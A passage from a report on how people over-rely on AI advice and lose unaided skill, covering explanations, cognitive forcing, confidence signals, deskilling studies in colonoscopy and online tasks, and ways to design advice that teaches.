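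Participants felt confident enough that answering was the logical choice, so their mistake was to believe the advice. That was understandable, because people are used to getting correct answers from AI models and nothing on the screen contradicted this one. The experiments show how people treat a fluent answer that they can't easily check, but not how often AI advice misleads people in general, because the researchers chose questions that the model got wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether "don't know" answers disappear to the same extent when the advice is usually right. If they do, the loss would be smaller in most cases, but users might also stop asking for a second opinion in the few cases that need one.

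### Few doctors, written cases and low stakes

Doctors' time is expensive, so most of these tests are small. *Do as AI say* used only eight cases so that enough physicians would finish. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, the confidence interval for the adjusted difference corresponds to a loss of 17 to 39 points per wrong case, or 0.8 to 2.0 points overall at a 5% error rate. This range accounts only for chance variation in the doctors' scores. The result also depends on which three errors the researchers planted among the six cases, and more blatant errors would probably have lowered scores less. A hospital with a fixed budget may therefore learn more by adding new cases than by having more doctors judge the same few.

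Written cases could bias the results in either direction. A doctor reading one can't examine or question the patient, so she has fewer chances to discover that the advice is wrong. But the relevant facts have already been picked out for her, while on a ward the one finding that contradicts the advice may be buried in a long record.

Low stakes probably make over-reliance look somewhat worse than it would be with real patients. Participants in the film experiments followed wrong advice less when they had even ten cents to lose. But doctors at work also have less time. Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts a ten-second countdown on half of the images. The experts moved further towards the system's estimates under the countdown, averaging 0.54 on a variant of the weight of advice, compared with 0.48 without it. They overturned 19 correct judgements in each condition, but their estimates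 in those cases were further from the truth under time pressure (27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4). Higher stakes could therefore reduce over-reliance while shorter deadlines increase it, and no experiment on old records can show which effect is stronger on a particular ward. A hospital could find out by planting occasional errors in live use, but only with a safeguard that stops the wrong advice before it reaches a patient.

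## Choosing how the advice is presented

If doctors accept too much wrong advice in a seeded-error test, changing how the advice is presented is usually cheaper for a hospital than retraining the system. The hospital could add explanations, make doctors think before they see the advice, show how confident the system is, or replace the recommendation with evidence. Any of these changes may also make doctors reject more correct advice.

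### Explanations

A doctor who can see why the system recommends a scan ought to notice when the reasoning is bad. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea with 1,626 online participants. Guo and colleagues later reanalysed the experiment. In earlier studies that seemed to support explanations, the AI was much more accurate than its users, so anything that made people agree with it would have raised their accuracy. Bansal and colleagues instead picked cases on which the AI and people did about equally well. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the law school admission test. One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short written argument.

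On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence figure were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words were right 88% of the time. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the law questions or book reviews either. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, it made them somewhat more accurate even when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone could spot the AI's mistakes on the book reviews, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these mistakes and became wary.

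The researchers also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. Participants then agreed less often with uncertain recommendations, but their accuracy did not clearly improve. A user who doubts the advice still has to find the right answer.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that such disappointing results arise because people weigh the effort of checking advice against the risk of accepting it unchecked. Reading an argument about a law question takes about as much effort as answering the question, so the argument gives people little reason to check. An explanation should help when checking it is much easier than doing the task.

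They tested this with mazes in five studies with 731 participants in total. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named the right one 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. If the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could find the mistake. In small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no difference to over-reliance. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced over-reliance, and participants also found the right exit more often. The reduction was smaller when the AI described its route in words ("left, up, right"), which takes more work to check.

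The doctor examining the swollen calf can check "left calf three centimetres thicker" in seconds if it comes with a link to the measurement in the record. Checking a paragraph about how clots form might take longer than examining the leg. But evidence in medicine is rarely as clear as a line through a wall.

Research on language models up to 2024 gave the idea some support. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu) reviewed about 50 papers and described two kinds of explanation that make checking easier. People found 50% more mistakes in AI-written summaries when the AI also criticised its own text. In another study, background facts from outside the system reduced agreement with wrong answers from 61% to 47%. However, wrong background facts also made people more confident in their own judgements.

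In medicine, the evidence on explanations remains discouraging. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias. It adds that clinicians defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, as Vasconcelos and colleagues would predict.

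### Making users think first

Cognitive forcing means designing the system so that users have to think before they can take its advice. Doctors already use checklists and planned pauses for this purpose when they make a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three versions for AI advice:

- Participants gave their own answer, then saw the advice and could change it.
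- Participants waited 30 seconds before the advice appeared.
- Participants saw the advice only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, others used one of the three forcing designs, and others had no AI.

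| Picking the ingredient | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, and most of the people who stopped following the AI found the right answer instead. But people in the forcing group still did much worse on these meals than people who had no AI. For the whole decision, including the choice of replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

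Accuracy across all the meals hardly changed, so forcing must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The published averages imply a fall from about 72% to about 67% on those meals. Vasconcelos and colleagues also describe the result as a drop in reliance on both wrong and right advice. A hospital might accept this trade-off if a missed clot is much worse than a needless scan, but only if most of the system's wrong recommendations miss clots.

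Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64 for advice shown immediately. They also trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, though both differences could be due to chance. The people who liked and trusted the system most tended to do worst when it was wrong. A company that chooses a design by asking users which they prefer may therefore pick the one that protects them least from wrong advice.

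Buçinca and colleagues also checked who benefited, using a questionnaire on how much people enjoy demanding thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of whole decisions that high scorers got right from 2% to 11%. For low scorers, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The two groups gained about equally on picking the ingredient alone, so the evidence that forcing favours people who enjoy thinking depends on the measure.

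The experiment found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, but some take more time than others. For a doctor who sees 30 patients a day, a 30-second wait per patient would add 15 minutes to the day, while a button would add almost no time. A hospital could start with the button and test whether it works, since the experiment was not designed to show that the three designs are equally good.

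In a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, a newer AI system gave its opinion on a case either before or after the doctor did. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional reference sources, but doctors and AI working together did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

### Confidence figures and hedged wording

A confidence figure should help the user decide which recommendations to check. This works only if confidence tracks accuracy, so that recommendations marked 95% are right more often than those marked 60%. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, 24 participants said they were more likely to accept the AI's answer above a certain level of confidence, usually between 80% and 100%. Applying such a rule takes almost no time, but it fails whenever the system gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

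An AI's stated certainty can sway people even when it doesn't indicate whether the AI is right. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which 208 online participants saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict of true or false and a certainty percentage. The researchers picked claims so that the AI was as likely to be wrong when its certainty was high as when it was low. Participants still accepted more of the high-certainty verdicts (62.6%) than the low-certainty ones (46.5%). Before a hospital shows such percentages to its doctors, it should compare them with the outcomes of its own past patients.

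Language models can also express doubt in words. Passi and colleagues report a study in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it. These phrases can also lower users' confidence in the system and slow users down. If the system hedges every answer, users cannot tell from the hedging which answers need checking.

Another option is to highlight the doubtful parts of an answer. In one study that Passi and colleagues describe, people researching cars with a language model were more than twice as accurate when the display marked words the model had been less likely to generate. The benefit was greatest where the model had made mistakes. Marking improbable words in computer code did not help programmers, but marking the parts they would probably need to edit made them faster and improved their code. A word can be improbable because the model had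 several equally good words to choose from, even when the answer is right.

Warren and colleagues tested a longer form of hedging. Some participants read an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, for example because two documents disagreed. Others read an argument for the verdict, and a control group saw only the verdict and the percentage.

| Share of verdicts accepted | Reasons for uncertainty | Argument for the verdict | No explanation |
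|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| AI wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |

The differences between the columns are small and could be due to chance. If they are real, explaining the uncertainty made people more cautious but no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, because the differences run in the same direction for both. Some participants found these explanations confusing.

### Evidence without a verdict

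Miller's "evaluative AI" removes the recommendation. As Warren and colleagues summarise the proposal, the system gives evidence for and against each possible answer and leaves the user to weigh it. The doctor would see the findings for and against a clot, and for and against a strained muscle, but no advice to order a scan that she could simply accept. The system still chooses which evidence to show, though, and she loses its judgement of how much each finding matters. That loss could be large if the system weighs findings better than she does.

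Every participant in the fact-checking experiment saw a verdict, so the experiment did not test this design, but it did test whether people use evidence that is easy to reach. Participants could open two documents from boxes on the same screen as the verdict, and they had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies that linked to outside pages, people clicked the links only 10% to 28% of the time.

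Explanations partly replaced this checking. Of the participants who saw no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% of those who read about the AI's uncertainty and 57% of those who read an argument for the verdict. Participants accepted wrong verdicts about as often with an explanation as without one, so reading fewer documents did no visible harm in this experiment, though it might if the explanation misrepresented the documents.

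Warren and colleagues conclude, plausibly, that access to the evidence helped participants assess the AI. Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much they helped. Participants still accepted 36% of wrong verdicts. Choosing to do more research also counted as rejecting the verdict, so participants could reject a verdict with no idea of the right answer.

A small trial run hints at what might happen without a verdict. The researchers first asked people to decide whether each claim was true, with no time limit. The first three people often read the documents and paid little attention to the AI's verdicts and explanations, so the researchers changed the question and added the time limit to draw attention back to the AI. But reading takes time. The full experiment took half an hour on average for eight claims, a practice example and a questionnaire, far longer than most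 doctors could spend on each recommendation.

The researchers had also removed the source names from the documents, and some participants tried to judge each document's reliability by its style. They tended to believe documents that contained statistics. A designer who presents evidence without a verdict should therefore say where each item came from, because users may otherwise treat statistics as a sign of quality.

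Sources that appear to support a wrong recommendation can do harm. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built an assistant that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw the assistant's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

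| | Physician judged that a source supported the answer | Physician found no supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right, physician wrong at first: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Assistant wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When physicians thought a source supported a wrong answer, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. The study had already made them commit to an answer and examine every source, so this kind of forcing did not protect them. But the numbers are small, and the physicians decided which sources were supportive. A physician already convinced by the answer may have read its sources more generously, so the table doesn't prove that the sources changed anyone's mind.

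Relying on supportive sources was also reasonable. The assistant was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians rating a question found a supporting source, and 66% of the time when they did not. The physicians lost more right answers through under-reliance than over-reliance. They failed to adopt the assistant's right answer 61 times, and abandoned a right answer 17 times when the assistant was wrong. The published figures imply that the assistant alone was right on about 88% of the 192 questions that three physicians rated. A hospital that responded to the 15 cases by making its doctors more suspicious of sources could easily lose more right answers than it gained.

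### A traffic light from other models

Qazi and colleagues tried a signal that comes from outside the advice. Their June 2026 preprint reports a follow-up to the trial with 44 doctors. They randomly divided 72 doctors with training in AI into two groups. As before, the doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional recommendations, but these now came from ChatGPT-5.1, and both groups received three with deliberate errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a coloured light.

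According to the trial's registry entry, three language models rated their confidence in each recommendation: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself. The average determined the colour:

- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests.
- Orange meant that it was above that figure but below 100%.
- Green meant that all three models were 100% confident. A general safety warning stayed on the screen even then.

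Reviewers marked the answers much as in the earlier trial. Doctors who saw the accuracy figure and the light scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it was about 15 points on each. If the advice were wrong in 5% of cases, that would raise a doctor's average score by about 0.8 points, minus any points lost by doubting correct advice.

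The result is promising because the signal takes only a glance to read and the trial used doctors and a recent language model. But the 7.6 points are an average over all six cases, so we can't tell from them whether doctors rejected more wrong advice, accepted more right advice, or both. Doctors also saw the two cues together. The accuracy figure may have made them more careful in general, while the light may have helped them see which cases needed care.

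It is also unclear whether the doctors' own judgment improved. A red light might prompt a doctor to reread the record and find the error herself. But she could also score higher by distrusting whatever was red and accepting the rest, which would mean relying on the light instead of ChatGPT. The difference matters much more when the light is wrong.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. Without a warning light, a doctor catches 20 of the errors and misses 30. With a light, she checks only the red recommendations and catches every error among them. She misses ten errors if the light turns red for 40 of them, but 35 if it turns red for only 15, which is worse than having no light. If the light that flags 40 errors also turns red for 10% of the 950 correct recommendations, it produces 95 false alarms alongside the 40 true ones, and she may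 learn to ignore it.

A light may catch fewer errors on a ward than in the trial. The researchers inserted the errors deliberately, so GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it had not made. In real use it would rate its own mistakes, and may be as confident in them as when it made them. The other two models would help only if they hadn't made the same mistake. Averaging the models' ratings can also hide a low rating from one of them. If ChatGPT's test accuracy were 85%, ratings of 100%, 100% and 60% would average about 87% and produce an orange light.

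An evaluator can test whether doctors rely on the light by deliberately including errors in both the light and the advice. Some doctors would see a green light on a wrong recommendation or a red light on a right one, while others would see the same case with the correct colour or no light. If doctors did worse with a misleading light than with none, they were relying on it. Adding a group that saw only the accuracy figure would separate the effect of the figure from that of the light.

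### Comparing the choices

The table rates the evidence for use by professionals, so a large experiment with online participants counts for less than its size would suggest.

| Choice | Effect on over-reliance | Effect on under-reliance | Cost in time | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation that argues for the advice | Often increases it | Often reduces it | Reading time, though highlighted words can speed up reading | Moderate: large online experiments, with similar warnings from medicine |
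| Explanation that is quick to check | Reduces it on hard tasks | Not clear | Can save time on hard tasks | Limited: mostly mazes and other online tasks |
| Cognitive forcing | Reduces it on some decisions | Probably increases it | From one click to 30 seconds or more | Limited: one online experiment with a simulated AI |
| Confidence figure | Can reduce it if the figure tracks accuracy, and increase it if the system is confidently wrong | Can increase it when right advice carries a low figure | Very little | Moderate that people respond to the figure, weak that they decide better |
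| Hedged wording | Reduces it in some studies | Not clear | Can slow users down | Limited: mixed results online |
| Advice with sources | May increase it when a source seems to support wrong advice | May reduce it when a source supports right advice | Time to read the sources | Limited: one study of physicians, showing an association |
| Evidence without a verdict | Leaves no recommendation to follow, but users may trust a poor selection of evidence | Users lose the system's weighing of the evidence | Probably the highest | Weak: the fact-checking experiment always showed a verdict |
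| Accuracy figure and traffic light | Probably reduces it when the light is right | Unknown | Very little | Limited: one trial with 72 doctors and written cases |

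## Checking what users can do without the system

Deskilling is a fall in unaided performance caused by using a system. For example, a doctor who relies on a traffic light may decide well for years and still struggle to recognise a blood clot when the computers are down. Seeded-error tests can't detect deskilling because users still have the system in front of them, so an evaluator has to test users without it.

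### The withdrawal test

In a withdrawal test, a hospital first asks all its doctors to diagnose a set of past patients without help. It then gives the system to a random half of the doctors for several months, while the others work as before. Finally, it removes the system and has everyone diagnose new cases unaided, once immediately and once after a delay. The table shows invented results, as the percentage of cases diagnosed correctly.

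| | Before | While half have the system | Just after removal | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors given the system | 70% | 82% | 68% | 72% |
| Doctors without it | 70% | 73% | 76% | 77% |

The 82% is not evidence of skill, because a doctor could reach it by copying an accurate system. After the system was removed, these doctors scored two points lower than at the start. The other doctors improved by six points over the same months by treating patients, so using the system left its users eight points lower than they would otherwise have been. A hospital with no comparison group would see only the two-point fall and might dismiss it as chance. Three months later the gap between the groups was five points, so part of the effect was temporary.

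The two sets of cases must be equally hard, which the hospital can ensure by giving half the doctors in each group the sets in reverse order. It also has to keep other AI tools out of the room, including those on doctors' phones.

### Lost skill, missing skill and giving up

A low unaided score can have several causes. An experienced doctor may have lost a skill. A trainee who has always worked with the system may never have learned it. A doctor who still knows how to assess a swollen calf may now give up sooner and order a scan whenever she is unsure.

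Comparing a doctor with her own earlier score shows whether she has got worse. In the invented example, two of the eight points are decline, and the other six are improvement that the doctors missed out on. Evaluators should compare trainees with others who learned without the system. To detect lost persistence, they should let doctors decline cases, and record how often they do so and how long they spend on the rest. A doctor who does much better when she has to answer every case still has the skill but needs a reason to use it.

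### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence of deskilling at work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems help by marking suspected growths on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

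*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres were in a randomised trial in which the date determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with examinations on AI-free days in the three months afterwards. Detection without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Other accounts sometimes differ from the journal article. For example, the review *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* gives the second figure as 22.1%.

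This was not a withdrawal test. The trial randomised days rather than doctors, and all 19 doctors worked both before and after the AI arrived, so no group carried on without it. The centres also kept using the AI, so a doctor might have it one day and not the next. Doctors could have got used to waiting for the marker without becoming less able to see an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without the AI.

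A before-and-after comparison also reflects anything else that changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients were somewhat younger, which lowers detection, and more of them were men, which raises it. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination. They also had no record of withdrawal time, which is how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. Doctors had 74% more examinations to do, so they may have inspected more quickly and found less without having become less skilled.

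All 19 doctors were very experienced, so the result may not apply to trainees. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% before AI was introduced, though that difference could be chance. At face value, the centres would have found more adenomas if they had never installed the AI. Budzyń and colleagues argue that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in them do worse without it than they did before they started using it. A simpler explanation for the lower rates is that fewer of the later patients had adenomas, which would have reduced detection both with and without AI.

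*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises another published criticism, that neither the average number of adenomas found per examination nor the number of advanced ones fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the detection rate. Advanced adenomas stayed at about 0.06 per examination, but they are so rare that the confidence interval includes a fall of nearly half.

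*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Norway in which thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
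|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After they lost access, neither group differed reliably from its starting point. The apparent rise from 31.9% to 36.3% almost disappears once the analysis accounts for differences between doctors, since three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Among the experienced doctors, the confidence interval still includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

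Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear after the AI is removed. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have had nothing to lose, because the AI had never improved their results. Among the less experienced doctors, ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill, since they reached the last phase about 17 months after the first and the study had no comparison group. There is even less evidence on doctors who learn with AI from the start. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report better results in later colonoscopies after training with AI, but their study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

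### Fractions, reading and logic puzzles

Randomised experiments avoid most of these problems, but they use simpler tasks and much shorter exposure. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 online participants. In the first two, people solved 11 or 12 fraction problems, and in the third they answered five reading questions. A random group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, with the current problem already in its prompt and, in the fraction experiments, the solution too. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

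| Last three problems | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with GPT-5 could pass that test by copying its answers. They excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it, so more weak solvers stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on an unaided test at the start. The gap was then six points, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be chance.

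In the reading experiment, both the drop in solved questions and the rise in skipping were clearer. If the people who had used AI had skipped as rarely as the others and had solved the extra questions at their usual rate, they would have solved about 82%, closing a little under half of the gap to 89%. The rest of the gap came from wrong answers, so giving up can't explain the whole effect, although people who have stopped trying also make careless mistakes.

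The difference more likely reflects recent practice than lost skill, since people don't forget how to add fractions in ten minutes. The group without AI had just practised on a dozen problems, while many in the other group had not. In the second experiment, 61% of those with GPT-5 said they used it mainly to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who mostly asked for hints solved 76%. But this comparison isn't randomised, and people who chose to use the AI differently probably also differed in ability or effort. That would explain why the 37 people who reported not using GPT-5 solved 89%, while the group that never had it solved 77%, although both had worked without help.

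Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, came closer to a full withdrawal test, because they measured everyone's unaided performance before and after a 20-minute middle phase. Their 124 participants used five logical clues to put six objects in order. During the middle phase, one group had no help. The other two groups could pay to have a simulated AI, which was always right, reveal where one object belonged. The price was a small part of the bonus in one group and a larger part in the other.

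All three groups improved, so the experiment is about people failing to gain skill rather than losing it. The number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. The difference between no help and cheap help is weak evidence because it passed only a lenient statistical test. Final accuracy was about the same in all three groups. The clearest difference was in speed. People who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had none. Going by the published numbers, 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help never did, which would dilute any effect of the AI.

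Wu and colleagues also show that assisted performance can mislead an evaluator. Predictions based on the middle phase overestimated how well people who had used the AI would do afterwards and underestimated how well the others would do. People who worked longer on their own before asking for help tended to improve more, while the number of requests was unrelated to improvement. This too is a correlation, but it is relevant to designing advice that preserves learning.

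Shen and Tamkin studied job skills in programmers learning a new tool. Wu and colleagues summarise the study as showing that AI assistance could weaken programmers' grasp of the concepts and their ability to read code and find mistakes in it. Some ways of using the AI kept programmers thinking and preserved what they learned. A programmer who finishes a task with AI but can't find the mistakes in the result is poorly equipped to supervise the AI on the next one. Liu and colleagues caution that the study's sample was small.

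### Four weeks of judging the news

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer. In three sessions over four weeks, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, judged them again, and judged new items alone. Of the 105 people who started, 67 completed the study and passed its attention checks.

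Accuracy rose by an average of 21.3 percentage points after people talked to the chatbot. This gain mostly reflects the chatbot's own accuracy, since the researchers had removed the items it got wrong. People who began with a wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations. Accuracy on the new items at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session, nearly all because people missed more fakes.

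The 15.3-point drop was measured just after people had finished a series of conversations with the chatbot. At the start of each session, about two weeks after they had last used it, their accuracy had fallen by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be chance. These start-of-session scores are the better guide to lasting skill. They give no sign that the conversations taught people to recognise fakes, but they don't show that people lost the ability either. Rani and colleagues suggest that dependence on the chatbot or tiredness lowered the scores at the end of each session.

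Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so we can't know how people would have done after four weeks without it. Participants may have grown bored with the task, or the later fakes may have been harder to spot. A comparison group that did not discuss the items with anyone would have separated the chatbot's effect from the effects of repetition.

### From minutes to years

The short experiments show that AI help can make people's unaided work worse immediately afterwards, at least when they can get the answers without effort. Evaluators can't extrapolate from a loss after ten minutes to the effect over a career, because the effect might build up, level off or vanish after an hour of unaided work. Liu and colleagues tested people only immediately after removing the AI, but they cite a randomised trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates still did worse some time after using AI for coursework.

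Low stakes may also have made participants give up sooner than doctors would with real patients. And a skill someone has practised for 20 years may be more durable than one they are just learning. But a ten-minute experiment cannot detect a slow decline in skills that people rarely use, which was the danger Bainbridge described in control rooms.

Researchers have studied this for longer in aviation. Margondai and colleagues report that, in research on pilots, automation left manual skills largely intact but weakened pilots' ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. A withdrawal test should therefore include unusual cases that require judgement, since users may still handle routine ones well.

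To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 22%, a hospital running such a test would need about 800 unaided examinations in each group. It would need more if some doctors find far more adenomas than others, and it may have to run the test jointly with several other hospitals.

### When losing a skill is acceptable

Losing some skills matters little, and a tool that takes over part of a task doesn't always erode the skills needed for the rest. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, that found using calculators improved students' skills. They say generative AI might be different because it can do the reasoning and writing that earlier tools left to people, but they call this a hypothesis with little support so far.

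A loss of unaided skill is easier to accept if the system is nearly always available and the work can wait when it isn't. Suppose, with invented figures, that doctors found adenomas in 28% of examinations before they had AI, and now find them in 33% with it and 22% without it. If the AI is available for 95% of examinations, the average is about 32%, and patients as a group are better off. The average falls below the original 28% only if the AI is missing from more than about 45% of examinations. Patients examined without the AI still get the 22% detection rate, so the hospital should postpone their examinations if it safely can.

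That calculation leaves out the skill's other uses. A doctor who has forgotten the formula for estimating the risk of a clot can look it up. If she can no longer tell a swollen calf from a normal one, she will enter the wrong findings into the system and won't notice when its advice doesn't match the condition of the patient's leg. Some skills are also needed to learn others. Liu and colleagues give the example of fractions, which students need before they can learn algebra, even though a calculator can do the sums.

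It also matters whether anyone could restore the skill. A doctor who is out of practice may recover with a few weeks of unaided work, but if a whole generation of doctors learns only with the system, eventually nobody will be left to teach the skill. A hospital can guard against this by having some doctors regularly work without the system, even if it accepts that most doctors will get worse at working unaided.

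## Designing advice that teaches

A hospital that makes some doctors work without the system protects their skill but loses the system's help on those days. It would do better if doctors also learned from the system while using it, as people already learn from one another. A junior doctor who asks a colleague about a swollen calf gets an answer for that patient and often learns something she can use for the next one. Researchers call this incidental learning because it is a by-product of the work.

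To teach a doctor in the same way, software has to leave some of the thinking to her, because people remember an answer better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it. It should also explain the point she got wrong. If she overlooked the patient's long flight, explaining the swelling she has just measured won't help. She also needs feedback, because otherwise she can't tell which of her judgements to change.

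### An explanation without an answer

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, used a nutrition quiz to test whether people learn from advice. Each question showed two meals and asked which contained more of a nutrient such as fat. Eight nutrition facts each came up in three questions, one before any help, one with advice from a simulated AI that was always right, and one afterwards without help.

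The researchers tried three kinds of AI help in separate experiments. In the first, participants saw a recommended answer and an explanation. In the second, they gave their own answer before seeing both, which is a form of cognitive forcing. In the third, they saw only the explanation, such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat", and had to work out which meal it favoured. In every experiment, participants also answered some questions without AI. After some of these they learned only whether they were right, and after others they also read the explanation.

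For people who improved, the learning score is the share of the possible improvement that they achieved:

- Learning = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

Someone who starts with half the answers right and has a learning score of 0.34 ends with 67% right.

| Help from the AI | Participants | Learning from the AI's help | Learning when told only "right" or "wrong" | Learning when also given the explanation |
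|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer first, then both | 268 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation alone | 221 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three kinds of help improved people's answers while they had it, but only the explanation given on its own taught them more than being told whether they were right. A repeat of the third experiment with new participants gave the same result. The experiments did not compare the three kinds of help directly, although each used the same two comparison conditions without AI.

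Gajos and Mamykina had expected people to learn from answering before they saw the AI's advice. Participants in that experiment read the same sort of sentence about avocados whether it came from the AI or with the quiz's verdict on their answer, but they learned much more when it came with the verdict. One possible reason is that the verdict left no doubt that they had been wrong, whereas they had been told that the AI was usually but not always right. People may also pay more attention to a correction than to optional advice. A hospital can apply this by sending each doctor the scan result, her first judgement and a sentence on the finding that should have decided the matter.

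The last question on each fact came only minutes after the help, so the experiments don't show how long the learning lasted. People who enjoy demanding thinking learned more from explanations alone than other people did (0.39 compared with 0.26).

### Explaining the user's likely mistake

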